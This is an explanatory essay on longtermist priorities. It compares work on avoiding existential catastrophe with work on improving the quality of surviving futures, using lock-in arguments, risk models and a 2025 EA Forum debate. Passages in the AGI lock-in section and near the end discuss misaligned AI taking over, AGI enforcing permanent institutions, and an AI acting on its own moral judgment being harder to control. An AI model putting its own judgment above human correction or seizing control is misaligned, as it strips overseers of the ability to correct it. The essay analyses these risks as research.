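History seems to be good evidence for persistence skepticism, since no government or moral code has stayed the same for long. Forethought replies that we can't infer from past change whether civilization will eventually settle into a lasting state. Its example is a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

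An effect can rival extinction in importance only if it could easily have gone differently, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and changes how valuable we expect the future to be. A permanent world anthem, for example, might meet the first two conditions but not the third.

MacAskill and Assadi use "lock-in" to mean entering a state that civilization is extremely unlikely ever to leave, even if leaving is possible. For example, an immortal ruler might be free to change the laws for a billion years and never want to. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. These are personal judgments, so they carry less weight than the arguments about how lock-in could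 happen.

### Institutions enforced by AGI

The most detailed of those arguments is in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They assume that people have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people could then build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say much less about whether anyone would do this.

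The founders would first have to record their values in enough detail to cover situations they never imagined. A written constitution can't do this, just as nobody can now ask the Bible's writers about a new technology. A digital mind that had learned the founders' values could answer such questions, and keeping several copies could protect its data from decay indefinitely. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong only 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five 0.001%. If the copies were kept in many places, the data would also survive any local disaster.

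Next, the founders would need AGI systems that acted on those values. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and his co-authors think the founders would face an easier version of the alignment problem than AI developers do today. Human-level systems would be enough, and an institution that already dominated the world could ban its rivals' AI and take as long as it liked to test its own. If people failed to solve even this version, misaligned AI would probably rule instead and might lock in its own goals.

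The systems would also have to keep their values while learning about a changing world. To check this, the institution could start an untouched copy of the original AGI and ask it to judge whether the experienced systems had strayed from their original values. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The institution could also reset its AI systems often, or have many of them judge a case separately and follow the majority.

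Finally, the institution can last only if nobody is able to overthrow it. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war, and other regimes have fallen to coups or broken up when a leader died. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and one with loyal AI soldiers and police would not depend on people who might rebel. If its energy sources didn't need sunlight, its machines could keep running for years after an asteroid impact darkened the sky. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman see alien civilizations as the main remaining threat.

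They think the arguments about storing values and resisting attack are solid, but are less sure that AGI systems would adopt the right values and keep them. Setting aside the possibility of aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. But the argument about resisting attack assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power, which may never exist. MacAskill suggests that rival countries could get a similar result by treaty if each could verify that the other's military AI would comply with the treaty.

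Other technologies could help rulers hold on to their values. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might design their subjects to approve of the regime, or people might alter their own minds so that they can never doubt their religion. Longer life alone may help much less. Finnveden and his co-authors mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

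A regime wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. Leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, a process MacAskill calls reaching "lock-in escape velocity." But for the regime to last forever, the risk of losing power must also fall quickly enough from one stage to the next. If the leaders have a 90% chance of getting through each stage, they have only a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and practically no chance of ruling forever. If the risk instead halves at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, their chance of ruling forever is about 81%.

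### Star systems that are easy to defend

Settling space could make some differences permanent without a world government. A territory is defense-dominant if its holder can keep it even against a much stronger attacker. MacAskill and Assadi think star systems may be defense-dominant once technology is mature. An attacker would have to cross enormous distances and hit precise targets from light-years away, while the defender could put clouds of dust in its path or threaten to destroy everything worth capturing.

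If so, whoever first held a star system could hold it indefinitely, so the method of allocation would matter a great deal. A "finders keepers" rule would favor the most powerful groups at the time of settlement, and an auction would favor the richest. Owners might later sell or give away some systems, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial allocation.

This could happen soon after AGI. According to Forethought, a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other reachable galaxy. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival.

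Defensive advantages on Earth have always been temporary. Castles and trenches protected their defenders until someone invented a way to overcome them. MacAskill answers that inventions must eventually run out, and if defenders have the advantage at that point, they will keep it. Nobody knows whether defenders will have the advantage then, since those future weapons don't exist.

Secure borders also do not prevent change inside a territory. A group might keep its star systems for a billion years but abandon its founding values in the first thousand. Defense dominance therefore preserves the division of resources among groups, but each group's values will last only if something else preserves them, such as immortality or an AGI-enforced constitution.

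### Drift, evidence and chance

An AGI with fixed goals would still gather evidence, which could change how it pursued them. The evidence could also change the goals themselves, because goals are made of concepts and concepts shift. For example, an AGI told to preserve democracy would have to decide what counts as one voter if digital citizens could copy themselves a million times before an election. After enough such decisions, its "democracy" might be unrecognizable. If concepts can shift without limit, a population of AGIs with supposedly fixed values could drift across almost the whole range of possible values.

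Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognize this danger, but reply that an institution sufficiently afraid of drift could keep its systems away from troubling arguments, or even halt philosophy and technological progress altogether. This would sacrifice a great deal, but a dictator might happily accept the loss. They also concede that institutions that pursued philosophy might all converge on similar behavior, in which case only those that refused to do so could preserve very different values.

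Chance could also end a lock-in. Rational agents sometimes have reason to act at random, for example to keep an opponent guessing, and over a long enough time an AGI ruler's random actions might let its subjects escape. With a one-in-a-million chance of escape each year, a regime would last a million years on average and have less than a 0.01% chance of lasting ten million. But an agent that chooses randomly among ways of serving its goal has no reason to include options that betray the goal, and a majority vote among many copies of the agent would filter out most accidents.

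Neither objection shows that early events eventually stop mattering. That would require the future after a lock-in ends to be as good as if the lock-in had never happened. Suppose a civilization that escapes from a long tyranny can expect a future worth 0.3, while one that was always free can expect 0.5. The tyranny would then still lower the expected value of the future after it had ended. The objections are stronger if civilization lasts for trillions of years and recovers completely, because a tyranny of a million years would then take up less than a millionth of the future.

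### The same test for survival

Survival has to last too. People who prevent extinction this century keep humanity alive only until the next catastrophe, and if the danger never falls, that may be soon. David Thorstad examines the consequences in *High risk, low reward* (2023), starting from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, each brings the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

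v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century. At 0.1%, it is worth 999 times as much.

Suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged. This adds fr to our chance of surviving the century. Surviving is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the future after it, or v/r in total. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv. Removing the century's risk completely (f = 1) gains v. The gain doesn't depend on r, because a higher r means more risk to remove this century but a less valuable future to save.

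Thorstad then lets value grow from one century to the next. With linear growth, the tenth century from now is ten times as valuable as the present one, and with quadratic growth it is a hundred times as valuable. The table shows what we would gain by cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
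| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |
| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | About 5 million v |

Growth makes safety more valuable, but mostly for people who think the risk is already low. Even lasting reductions add little value when risk is high. If every century has the same value v and the risk is 20% per century, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains about 0.56v, and cutting it by nine tenths gains 45v. Thorstad concludes that people who believe existential risk is very high have less reason to think that reducing it is astronomically valuable, though many longtermists believe both.

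However, trajectory changes have no advantage in this model. If humanity is likely to die out within a few centuries, better institutions won't last long either. At a 20% risk per century, making every future century 1% better is worth 0.04v, slightly less than the 0.05v gained by lowering this century's risk from 20% to 19%. Constant risk undermines strong longtermism generally, but it barely changes how improving survival compares with improving quality.

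### Whether the danger will pass

Longtermists can reply that the risk will not stay constant. According to the time of perils hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has recently gained the power to destroy itself and will be much safer once it learns to manage that power. If the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period and 0.01% afterwards, the gain from removing this century's risk depends mainly on how long the period lasts.

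| Length of the perilous period | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 2,000v |
| 5 centuries | About 820v |
| 20 centuries | About 30v |
| Forever | v |

The later risk matters just as much. If it fell only to 1%, the gain with five perilous centuries would be about 9v instead of 820v. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is not well supported, but a longtermist doesn't have to be confident of it. Someone who gave 10% credence to the five-century version with a later risk of 0.01%, and otherwise expected constant risk, would still value removing this century's risk at about 83v. Because 10% is an ordinary probability, the usual worries about tiny chances of enormous value hardly apply.

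This reply is hard to combine with persistence skepticism, though. For risk to stay at 0.01% for thousands of centuries, something has to keep it there. If that is a world government that permanently controls dangerous weapons, then institutions can last, along with their faults. If it is the settlement of many star systems, so that no single disaster can reach everyone, the first settlers' choices may last as well. A skeptic could coherently answer that being spread out keeps people safe whatever they come to value, but this requires the settlements to last while every difference between better and worse ways of founding them disappears.

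### Whether only extinction reduces the future population

Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden give another reason to question the special status of extinction in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because the survivors of the second war could rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden accept his ethics for the sake of argument but ask whether the population would return to the level it would otherwise have reached, which depends on why people have children.

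| What determines family size | What happens after half of humanity dies and its capital survives |
|---|---|
| Cultural norms | People have as many children as before, so the population stays half as large as it would have been |
| Scarce natural resources | Each survivor has more resources and more children, so the population recovers fully |
| Parents' choices between children and other goods | Survivors are richer, but higher wages make time with children more costly, so the population may recover partly or shrink further |

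Wars destroy factories and cities as well as people. If a nuclear war destroyed half the population and half the capital, each survivor would have about as much capital as before and earn about the same wage. In models where all capital can be rebuilt, survivors would have no economic reason to have more or fewer children, and the population would stay half as large as it would have been without the war. By the same reasoning, a war that destroyed 99% of both would permanently remove 99% of the future population, so the difference between Parfit's two wars would be only 1% of the future population.

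Alexandrie and Eden compare such disasters with extinction by dividing the proportion of lives lost in the long run by the proportion lost at once. The ratio is 1 for both extinction and the nuclear war just described. They argue that if governments already spend on each danger until the last dollar spent on each saves the same number of present lives, a longtermist should add money where this ratio is highest. In their calibration of the model of parents' choices, the ratio peaks at just under 2.4, for disasters that kill about 35% of people. They treat this only as evidence that some disasters could have a ratio above 1.

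Alexandrie and Eden also describe a programme that would save lives while keeping capital per person the same. It would provide bednets, at about $5,000 per life saved, and add $40,000 of capital for each survivor. If the increase in population is permanent and the future holds 10^24 lives, $100 would add about 2.75 × 10^11 lives, over a thousand times what Greaves and MacAskill estimate for biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden don't recommend the programme, and warn that the estimate assumes their model of fertility holds indefinitely.

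The comparison is also hard to apply in practice, because money for pandemic defenses reduces the risk of mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics together. A donor can rarely choose to prevent only disasters that kill 35% of people. This makes the ratios for real projects more alike, but it does not restore extinction's special status.

The assumption about fertility is the weaker point. A civilization that keeps growing will eventually run short of resources, if only because it can reach a limited number of galaxies. Its population will then depend on those resources rather than on how many people survived a war long before. Alexandrie and Eden note that in this case adding resources would permanently raise the population, so saving lives would still not be the only way to affect it. But the loss from a temporary setback would be very small. They cite Ord's estimate that each year of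 delay in settling space puts about 0.00000002% of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. If the survivors of Parfit's first war needed an extra thousand years to rebuild, they would lose about 0.00002% of it, while the second war would lose all of it.

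## Survival and quality compared at the margin

Even if some changes short of catastrophe can last, people who care about the distant future must still decide where an extra dollar or year of work would do the most good. Funding a reform that would last a billion years is a poor use of money if nobody knows how to bring it about. Critics of Maxipok therefore have to point to projects that could, at a reasonable cost, make the future much better if humanity survives.

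MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* compares the two kinds of work with a simple model. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, derives it in full. The expected value of the future is roughly

S × F.

S ("surviving") is the probability that no event this century almost guarantees a future worth about zero. F ("flourishing") is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense. The best feasible future is worth 1, and anything within 0.001 of zero counts as about zero. A permanent regime that achieved 1% of possible value would therefore count as survival with a low F, although it would be an existential catastrophe if that term covered any future achieving less than 10% of possible value.

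The model assumes that we cannot affect the risk of catastrophe in later centuries. That risk then reduces the value of every option by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect how the options compare. But the assumption excludes one possible benefit of better institutions, that they might keep people safe long after 2100.

### The size of a gap and the cost of closing it

MacAskill puts S above 80% and F below 10%. At exactly 80% and 10%, the future is worth 0.08. Certain survival would raise this by 0.02, to 0.10, while perfect quality would raise it by 0.72, to 0.80, a gain 36 times as large. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates that Forethought considers reasonable and adds an exchange rate between survival and quality.

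| S | F | Gain from perfect safety | Gain from perfect quality | Second gain divided by first | Relative rise in F worth one percentage point of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 | 1.54% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 | 1.25% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 | 1.05% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 | 1.01% |

Because the model multiplies S by F, the trade-off at 80% survival is the same as in Ord's example, with one percentage point of survival worth a 1.25% relative rise in quality. If F is 10%, raising survival by one point or raising F to 10.125% adds 0.001 to the product. Removing the whole 20% risk is worth a 25% relative rise in quality, from 10% to 12.5%.

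The ratio between the two gaps grows about five thousandfold from the top of the table to the bottom, but the exchange rate hardly changes because it depends only on S. A low F means that quality has a lot of room to rise, not that the next 1.25% is easy to achieve. Similarly, ageing takes far more years of life than road accidents do, but $50 spent on a seat belt would probably extend someone's life more than $50 spent on slowing ageing.

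Suppose the same budget could remove either 1% of the risk of catastrophe or 0.01% of the shortfall in quality. The safety project would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 80.2%, which adds 0.0002 to expected value. The quality project would raise F from 10% to 10.009%, which adds 0.000072, about a third as much, even though the shortfall in quality is 36 times as large a problem.

An argument for improving quality can also overreach if it considers only how much value is at stake. According to *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a response on the EA Forum, if value is the product of hundreds of factors, an average future might have only about 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one. Improving quality would then probably be more important than survival even if it were extremely difficult. But the same assumption that makes the gap so large also makes it hard to close, because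 people would have to get nearly all of those factors right before a surviving future was worth even 1% of the best.

A better argument for quality is that the worlds most at risk of catastrophe may also be the ones where survival is worth least. In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a quality of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a quality of 1% and a 38% risk. The overall risk is 20%. But if we learn that our efforts have prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world. The future we saved therefore has an expected value of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%. Removing all risk adds 0.0038, instead of the 0.02 it would add if risk and quality were independent.

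The correlation could also run the other way. If future AI systems can get far more out of each unit of computation than today's, they may be more dangerous, but a civilization that survived them could achieve more. Forethought thinks the first effect is probably stronger but admits this is debatable. The example also assumes that the rescue leaves the world as badly run as before. A treaty that reduced the risk by making governments cooperate might raise quality too.

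### From an action to a lasting improvement

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) collects proposals for raising quality and warns that many will probably turn out to be misguided or even harmful. Some would delay decisions that people might never be able to reverse, and others would improve those decisions. For either kind to work, somebody has to adopt the proposal, it has to influence what people do once they have advanced AI, and that influence has to last, perhaps through a lock-in, and make the future better than it would have been otherwise.

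One proposal is to delay the allocation of resources in space. A new space law could include a clause forbidding claims to resources beyond the solar system without international agreement. Forethought thinks an advocate might get this adopted with little opposition, since governments think rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely in the next few decades. If the clause held, people would have time to think before dividing up nearly all the resources humanity could ever use.

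It is doubtful whether a country would obey the clause once it could profit from breaking it. The incentive could be huge even within the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country that seized resources there could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Agreeing to the clause now, when it requires no sacrifice, is weak evidence that a country would comply then. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* adds that a treaty written now might be worse than one that superintelligent AI could later help us write. This is a stronger objection to dividing up space now than to a temporary ban, which leaves the division to later negotiators.

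Reauthorization clauses apply the same idea to laws and institutions in general. Unless people renew it, a law with such a clause expires after, for example, twenty years or a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should expire after 19 years because, he said, the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, is a modern precedent. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. Because the first agreements were temporary, other countries were more willing to join the United States in the project.

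Intelsat is good evidence that governments will accept temporary arrangements and later replace them. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so with an institution that controlled superintelligent AI, because its leaders might be able to dictate the terms of renewal. We also don't know that the replacement would be better, since good laws would expire along with bad ones. Suppose that renewal repairs half of the bad laws but destroys a quarter of the good ones, and that repairing a bad law does as much good as losing a good one does harm. Expiry dates then help only if more than a third of the original laws are bad.

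Early rules on digital beings could affect even more lives. Forethought expects almost all future beings to be digital, because they could copy themselves quickly and live in places where humans can't. If people come to depend on owning such beings, they may never want to stop. Companies and governments could therefore adopt principles of digital welfare now, even vague ones, hoping that later laws will build on them.

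Anthropic has already hired staff to work on AI welfare, so the first step is possible. But an early precedent helps only if it sets good rules, and we don't know which rules would be good. If humans own digital minds as they now own software, they may create an enormous class of slaves. If digital minds get the vote, they could soon outnumber humans and decide everything. Forethought has no settled answer, and it warns that giving AI systems too many rights too early could make humans more likely to lose control of them.

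The fourth proposal is to distribute control of advanced AI so that no single country, company or leader can use it to rule everyone else. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already hold essential parts of the supply chain for computer chips, and American allies could build more chip factories and data centers of their own. Militaries could buy AI from several suppliers, and developers could train their systems to refuse to help with a coup.

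Of the four proposals, this one has the best-supported early steps, because several countries already have some bargaining power. But they might lose it once AI could design and build chip factories without them. It is also uncertain how much better the future would be if many groups shared power, since they could trade with one another but also make threats. Some ways of spreading power could also start an arms race. The clearest benefit is a lower chance of permanent dictatorship, but many such dictatorships would be existential catastrophes on Bostrom's definition, so someone following Maxipok would already have reason to support the proposal.

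In all four cases, we have more reason to think the action could change the future than to think it would improve it. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes this objection to MacAskill's work on persistence. It calls his arguments that present events could have lasting effects surprisingly strong, but finds no evidence that the effects on expected value are predictable. Immortality, for instance, might keep tyrants in power forever, or it might give people enough time to learn from their mistakes.

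A reform can be worthwhile even when it is somewhat uncertain whether it will help or harm. Suppose a reform has a 60% chance of making surviving futures 1% better and a 40% chance of making them 1% worse. Its expected effect is a 0.2% improvement, which at 80% survival is worth as much as 0.16 percentage points of survival. With odds of 51 to 49, the reform is worth a tenth of that. Longtermists would still consider this a large benefit, since they count far smaller reductions in risk as important. But few people could honestly claim to distinguish a 51% chance of doing good from a 49% chance, at which the reform would be harmful in expectation.

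### Whether neglect makes the work cheaper

MacAskill's case for quality relies heavily on how few people work on it. If each doubling of resources achieves the same amount of progress, going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Someone who joins the smaller field then contributes about a hundred times as much, provided the two problems are equally large and respond equally well to effort.

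Forethought expects this difference to persist because people already have strong reasons to want to survive. The US government values a prevented death at around $10 million, an estimate of what citizens would pay to reduce their own risks. At that rate, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill every American is worth $10,000 per person, or over $1 trillion for the whole country. Forethought doesn't expect the government to spend that much, but expects spending to grow as the dangers become more obvious. Hardly anyone feels a similar need to ensure that people use distant galaxies well.

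That indifference may also make the work harder. Advocates for pandemic defenses may only have to show people that the danger is real to get more money, while advocates for the rights of digital minds may have to persuade people to care about something new, against their own financial interests. Forethought points out that a single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, while most plans for governing space or digital minds need laws and often treaties. Work done now may also prove irrelevant, since some of the problems will arise only after AI has transformed the economy.

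Forethought guesses that work on quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two factors roughly cancel out. It also guesses that the problem of low quality is about 100 times as large. Multiplying the three guesses gives quality an advantage of between 10 and 1,000 times, but Forethought concludes only that quality is "at least in the same ballpark of priority" as survival. This caution is sensible because the guess about tractability is the least certain of the three, and MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view. If work on quality were 10,000 times less tractable, its advantage in scale and neglect would disappear.

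Forethought thinks such a large difference is unlikely. Suppose that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem solves 10% of it. If a problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the original resources. If a problem is ten times more tractable, a single doubling solves all of it. Most problems on which people can make any progress should therefore differ in tractability by no more than about a hundredfold. This argument assumes that more effort always helps at least a little, so it doesn't cover problems on which nobody can make progress or projects that are as likely to do harm as good.

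Forethought's main reason for optimism is the history of AI safety. A decade before it wrote, people who worried about AI takeover had almost nowhere to work or donate. Researchers then clarified the problem and founded new organizations, and there are now dozens of places to do this work. This is good evidence that a neglected field can grow to absorb money and talent. Showing that the problem itself was tractable would require evidence that the field has reduced the risk of takeover.

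Work on quality is also a new field, and Forethought wrote in August 2025 that it looks better if AGI is at least three years away, because otherwise the results may come too late. Forethought suggests that many people should build skills or savings to use when better opportunities appear.

### The Existential Choices debate

From 17 to 23 March 2025, readers of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, could vote on a statement that, "on the margin", work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" is better than work on "increasing the value of futures where we survive." Voters placed their avatars on a line across the Forum's front page, from "strong disagree" to "strong agree", and could attach a comment. Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) gathered the comments and listed each commenter's first and latest votes, so readers could see who had changed their mind.

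*Announcing*, the post that introduced the debate, defined "on the margin" as wherever the next talented person or funder without a preference would achieve the most, so voters had to consider tractability. "Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth. The two goals counted as mutually exclusive, because otherwise people who thought that preventing extinction was the best way to improve the future would have had to give a neutral answer.

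The organizers' summary, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image rather than a number. Even a precise average would be weak evidence of what longtermists in general believe, and weaker evidence of what the public believes, because the voters were Forum users who chose to take part.

The vote did not test Maxipok either. A permanent dictatorship or a future full of suffering is an existential catastrophe, but preventing one counted in the vote as increasing the value of futures where we survive. So did preventing an AI takeover that killed every human, if the AI went on to build a civilization. In a comment on the Forum's page *Existential Choices Debate Week*, MacAskill pointed out that most AI safety work therefore belonged on the quality side, and he expected few people who understood the statement to agree with it. Another commenter thought stopping AI takeover was a very good use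 of people's time, but could not tell which way to vote without knowing whether a takeover that left humans alive counted as extinction.

Several participants objected to choosing between survival and quality. The Forum user jackva saw little point in settling the question, because few projects predictably serve one goal and not the other. A commenter on the announcement compared the situation to a serious car crash, which is worth avoiding both because it could kill you and because it could make your life much worse if you survived. Preventing AI takeover might likewise be the best way to achieve both goals. Another contributor listed activities that would mainly improve the future without making survival much more likely, but thought they had less leverage than work that does both.

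This objection is strong when people are choosing between broad fields such as AI safety and space governance, but weaker when they are choosing what to do within a field. For example, developers could make an AI corrigible, so that it lets humans correct it, or give it good values of its own. An AI with good values might give its users wiser advice, and if it ever took power it might build a better civilization. But Forethought warns that the two aims may involve major trade-offs, since an AI that acts on its own moral judgment may be harder to control. At 80% survival, quality would have to improve by about 1.27% in relative terms to offset each percentage point of extra catastrophic risk.

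## Maxipok as a rule of thumb, and its rivals

The practical defense of Maxipok is that a simple rule might lead people who want to improve the long-run future to better choices than attempting the full calculation, because they don't know most of the numbers it requires. Hardly anyone can judge, for example, whether a new way of training AI would make the distant future 1.27% better. This defense fits what Bostrom wrote better than the precise version that MacAskill and Assadi tested does.

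### Judging a rule by its results

Owen Cotton-Barratt defended Maxipok in a reply to *Against Maxipok*, which appeared on the EA Forum on 20 January 2026. In the reply, collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he calls it "a type error" to talk of Maxipok being false, because it is a heuristic, like "Look both ways before crossing the road", which is neither true nor false. A heuristic is good if it usually leads people to good choices, and especially if it does so more often than the other rules they might reasonably have adopted.

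Cotton-Barratt distinguishes the heuristic from strong Maxipok, the claim that the rule applies so broadly that nearly everyone who wants the best outcomes, impartially considered, should adopt it as a guiding principle. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi are mostly arguing against this claim, and he rejects it too. But he worries that people who confuse it with the heuristic will reject both.

Cotton-Barratt has some reason to complain. *Beyond Existential Risk* introduces Maxipok as a "useful rule of thumb", but its conclusion describes the rule as the view that minimizing existential risk should be altruists' "sole focus". However, Bostrom invites the stronger reading when he writes that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind, and Cotton-Barratt concedes that some of Bostrom's writing supports strong Maxipok.

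A rule of thumb can also be right in most cases and still do more harm than good. Suppose a foundation uses Maxipok for a hundred decisions. In each of 99 decisions, the rule improves the outcome by 0.0001 of the best future's value. In the other, it leads the foundation to help create the strong world government, which lowers expected value by 0.04. The 99 gains total only 0.0099, so the rule has done harm overall. MacAskill and Assadi therefore have good reason to test Maxipok on the decisions with the highest stakes. A defender can answer that governments writing a permanent constitution have years to think and plenty of experts, so they don't need a rule of thumb. That seems fair, but it limits Maxipok to smaller choices, such as which charity to fund.

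In those smaller choices, ignoring the quality of the future can be wise if people are bad at predicting it. Suppose a donor can fund either a safety project worth 10 units or a reform worth 30 if it helps and −30 if it backfires. The reform is better only if its chance of helping is above two thirds. At 80%, its expected value is 18 units, which is 8 more than the safety project's. At 60%, it is 6 units, which is 4 less. Some reforms that seem to have an 80% chance of helping may really have a 60% chance. If these outnumber the true 80% reforms by more than two to one, donors do better on average by ignoring both kinds and funding safety. Nobody knows the actual proportion, because nobody can yet check the results of reforms intended to last a million years.

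Cotton-Barratt also points out that the precise version of Maxipok is about whether certain actions exist, so MacAskill and Assadi can refute it by showing that some actions are much better than the ones that reduce risk the most. But before giving up Maxipok, he would want practical guidelines for finding those actions. He acknowledges that they make suggestions, but finds no direct argument that people who pursued those suggestions would do better in expectation than people who followed Maxipok.

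This criticism is mostly right about *Beyond Existential Risk*. Forethought's other essays compare the two kinds of work, but the comparison depends on a guess about tractability. However, the demand for results also applies to Maxipok's defenders. If we should judge the principle by how well it guides people, they need evidence that people who follow it have made catastrophe less likely, and nobody can observe a risk falling from 20% to 19%.

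### When most lasting losses are catastrophes

Cotton-Barratt argues that MacAskill and Assadi chose so strong a version of Maxipok that they needed an implausibly strong version of Dichotomy to support it. He doubts that Bostrom would have accepted either. He finds a weaker claim more intuitive. He suggests that most lock-ins that predictably affect the long run and move us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would be without any lock-in, so they would themselves be existential catastrophes.

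Under the weaker claim, surviving futures can have any value, but a lasting mistake usually destroys nearly all of the future's value. This may be true if, as Cotton-Barratt suggests, great futures depend on a process that keeps producing good decisions. A regime that permanently ended moral inquiry would then destroy far more than 5% of the future's value.

The 10% threshold here is relative to the value we could otherwise expect, much like Greaves's test with α at 90%. If surviving futures are worth 7% of the best on average, a lock-in counts as a catastrophe only if it leaves less than 0.7% of the best future's value. A comfortable but stagnant regime fixed at 2% would not count, because it would leave 29% of what we could expect. Bostrom compares outcomes with what humanity could have achieved, and 2% of that is clearly a "small part". Whether most bad lock-ins are catastrophes therefore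 depends partly on which comparison we use.

It also matters whether "most" counts kinds of lock-in or expected loss. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of harmful lock-in. Eight are catastrophic and would destroy 95% of the future's value, while two are milder and would destroy half. The catastrophic kinds then account for 88% of the expected loss, and someone who worked only on them would miss little. But if each milder kind is ten times as likely as each catastrophic kind, the catastrophic kinds account for only 43%. For Maxipok to be a good guide, catastrophic lock-ins have to make up most of the loss that we can prevent, and we can't tell whether they do from a list of possible disasters.

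Cotton-Barratt himself mentions an exception, in which the universe is divided evenly between a civilization that will do good things with its half and one that won't. If the good civilization would otherwise have had everything, and the other produces nothing of value, the division halves the value of the future. The remaining value is still well above 10%, so the division is not an existential catastrophe. With an 80% chance of survival, raising the good civilization's share from 50% to 60% would be worth as much as raising the chance of survival to 96% (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 × 0.5). Someone who thought only about existential catastrophes would overlook this.

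Maxipok does better if the alternative to division is a winner-take-all contest. With even odds, both options have an expected value of 0.5, and division guarantees an OK outcome. But if the good civilization had a 60% chance of winning, the contest would be worth 0.6, and someone following Maxipok would still choose division.

One exception doesn't seriously weaken a rule of thumb. But if star systems are easy to defend, permanent division may be the normal outcome for a civilization that settles space, and the weaker Dichotomy would then fail in the most important case. The weaker Dichotomy also covers only changes for the worse. A founding charter that permanently raised the value of the future from 0.3 to 0.4 would be a lock-in too, and people who looked only for disasters to prevent would have no reason to write it.

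### Whether rivals can agree on survival

Another commenter on the Forum thought Maxipok would be easier to coordinate around than its rivals, because it doesn't seem to commit anyone to a particular future. The United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to choose them. The commenter feared that people who abandoned Maxipok would move towards "pivotal acts", an AI safety term for drastic steps a small group takes to change the course of the world.

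Suppose two powers each value a world led by themselves at 1, a world led by their rival at 0.6 and extinction at 0, and each has an even chance of leading. If they cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, each gains 0.08. If one of them instead raises its own chance of leading by ten points, it gains 0.04 and the other loses 0.04. The powers share an interest in safety but compete over leadership, so a treaty about safety should be easier to negotiate than one about leadership.

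People with different moral views can also support such a treaty. Bostrom notes that an existential catastrophe would frustrate a great many strong preferences, which is bad if morality is about giving people what they want. We may owe it to our ancestors to pass on what they left us. Religious believers might expect God to be displeased if humans destroyed his masterpiece. Bostrom adds that people who hold these views may disagree a great deal about how much priority preventing such a catastrophe deserves.

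However, the argument supports agreement on preventing extinction better than it supports Maxipok. Bostrom defines extinction and permanent stagnation in descriptive terms, but identifying a flawed realization requires a judgment about values. Suppose the two powers despise each other's way of life, and each values a world led by its rival at 0.05 instead of 0.6. With a 10% threshold, each would regard the other's permanent victory as an existential catastrophe. Following Maxipok would then lead the powers into a race. Each would accept a 10% risk of extinction to raise its chance of victory, if extinction is avoided, from 50% to 60%, because its overall chance of an OK outcome would rise from 50% to 54%.

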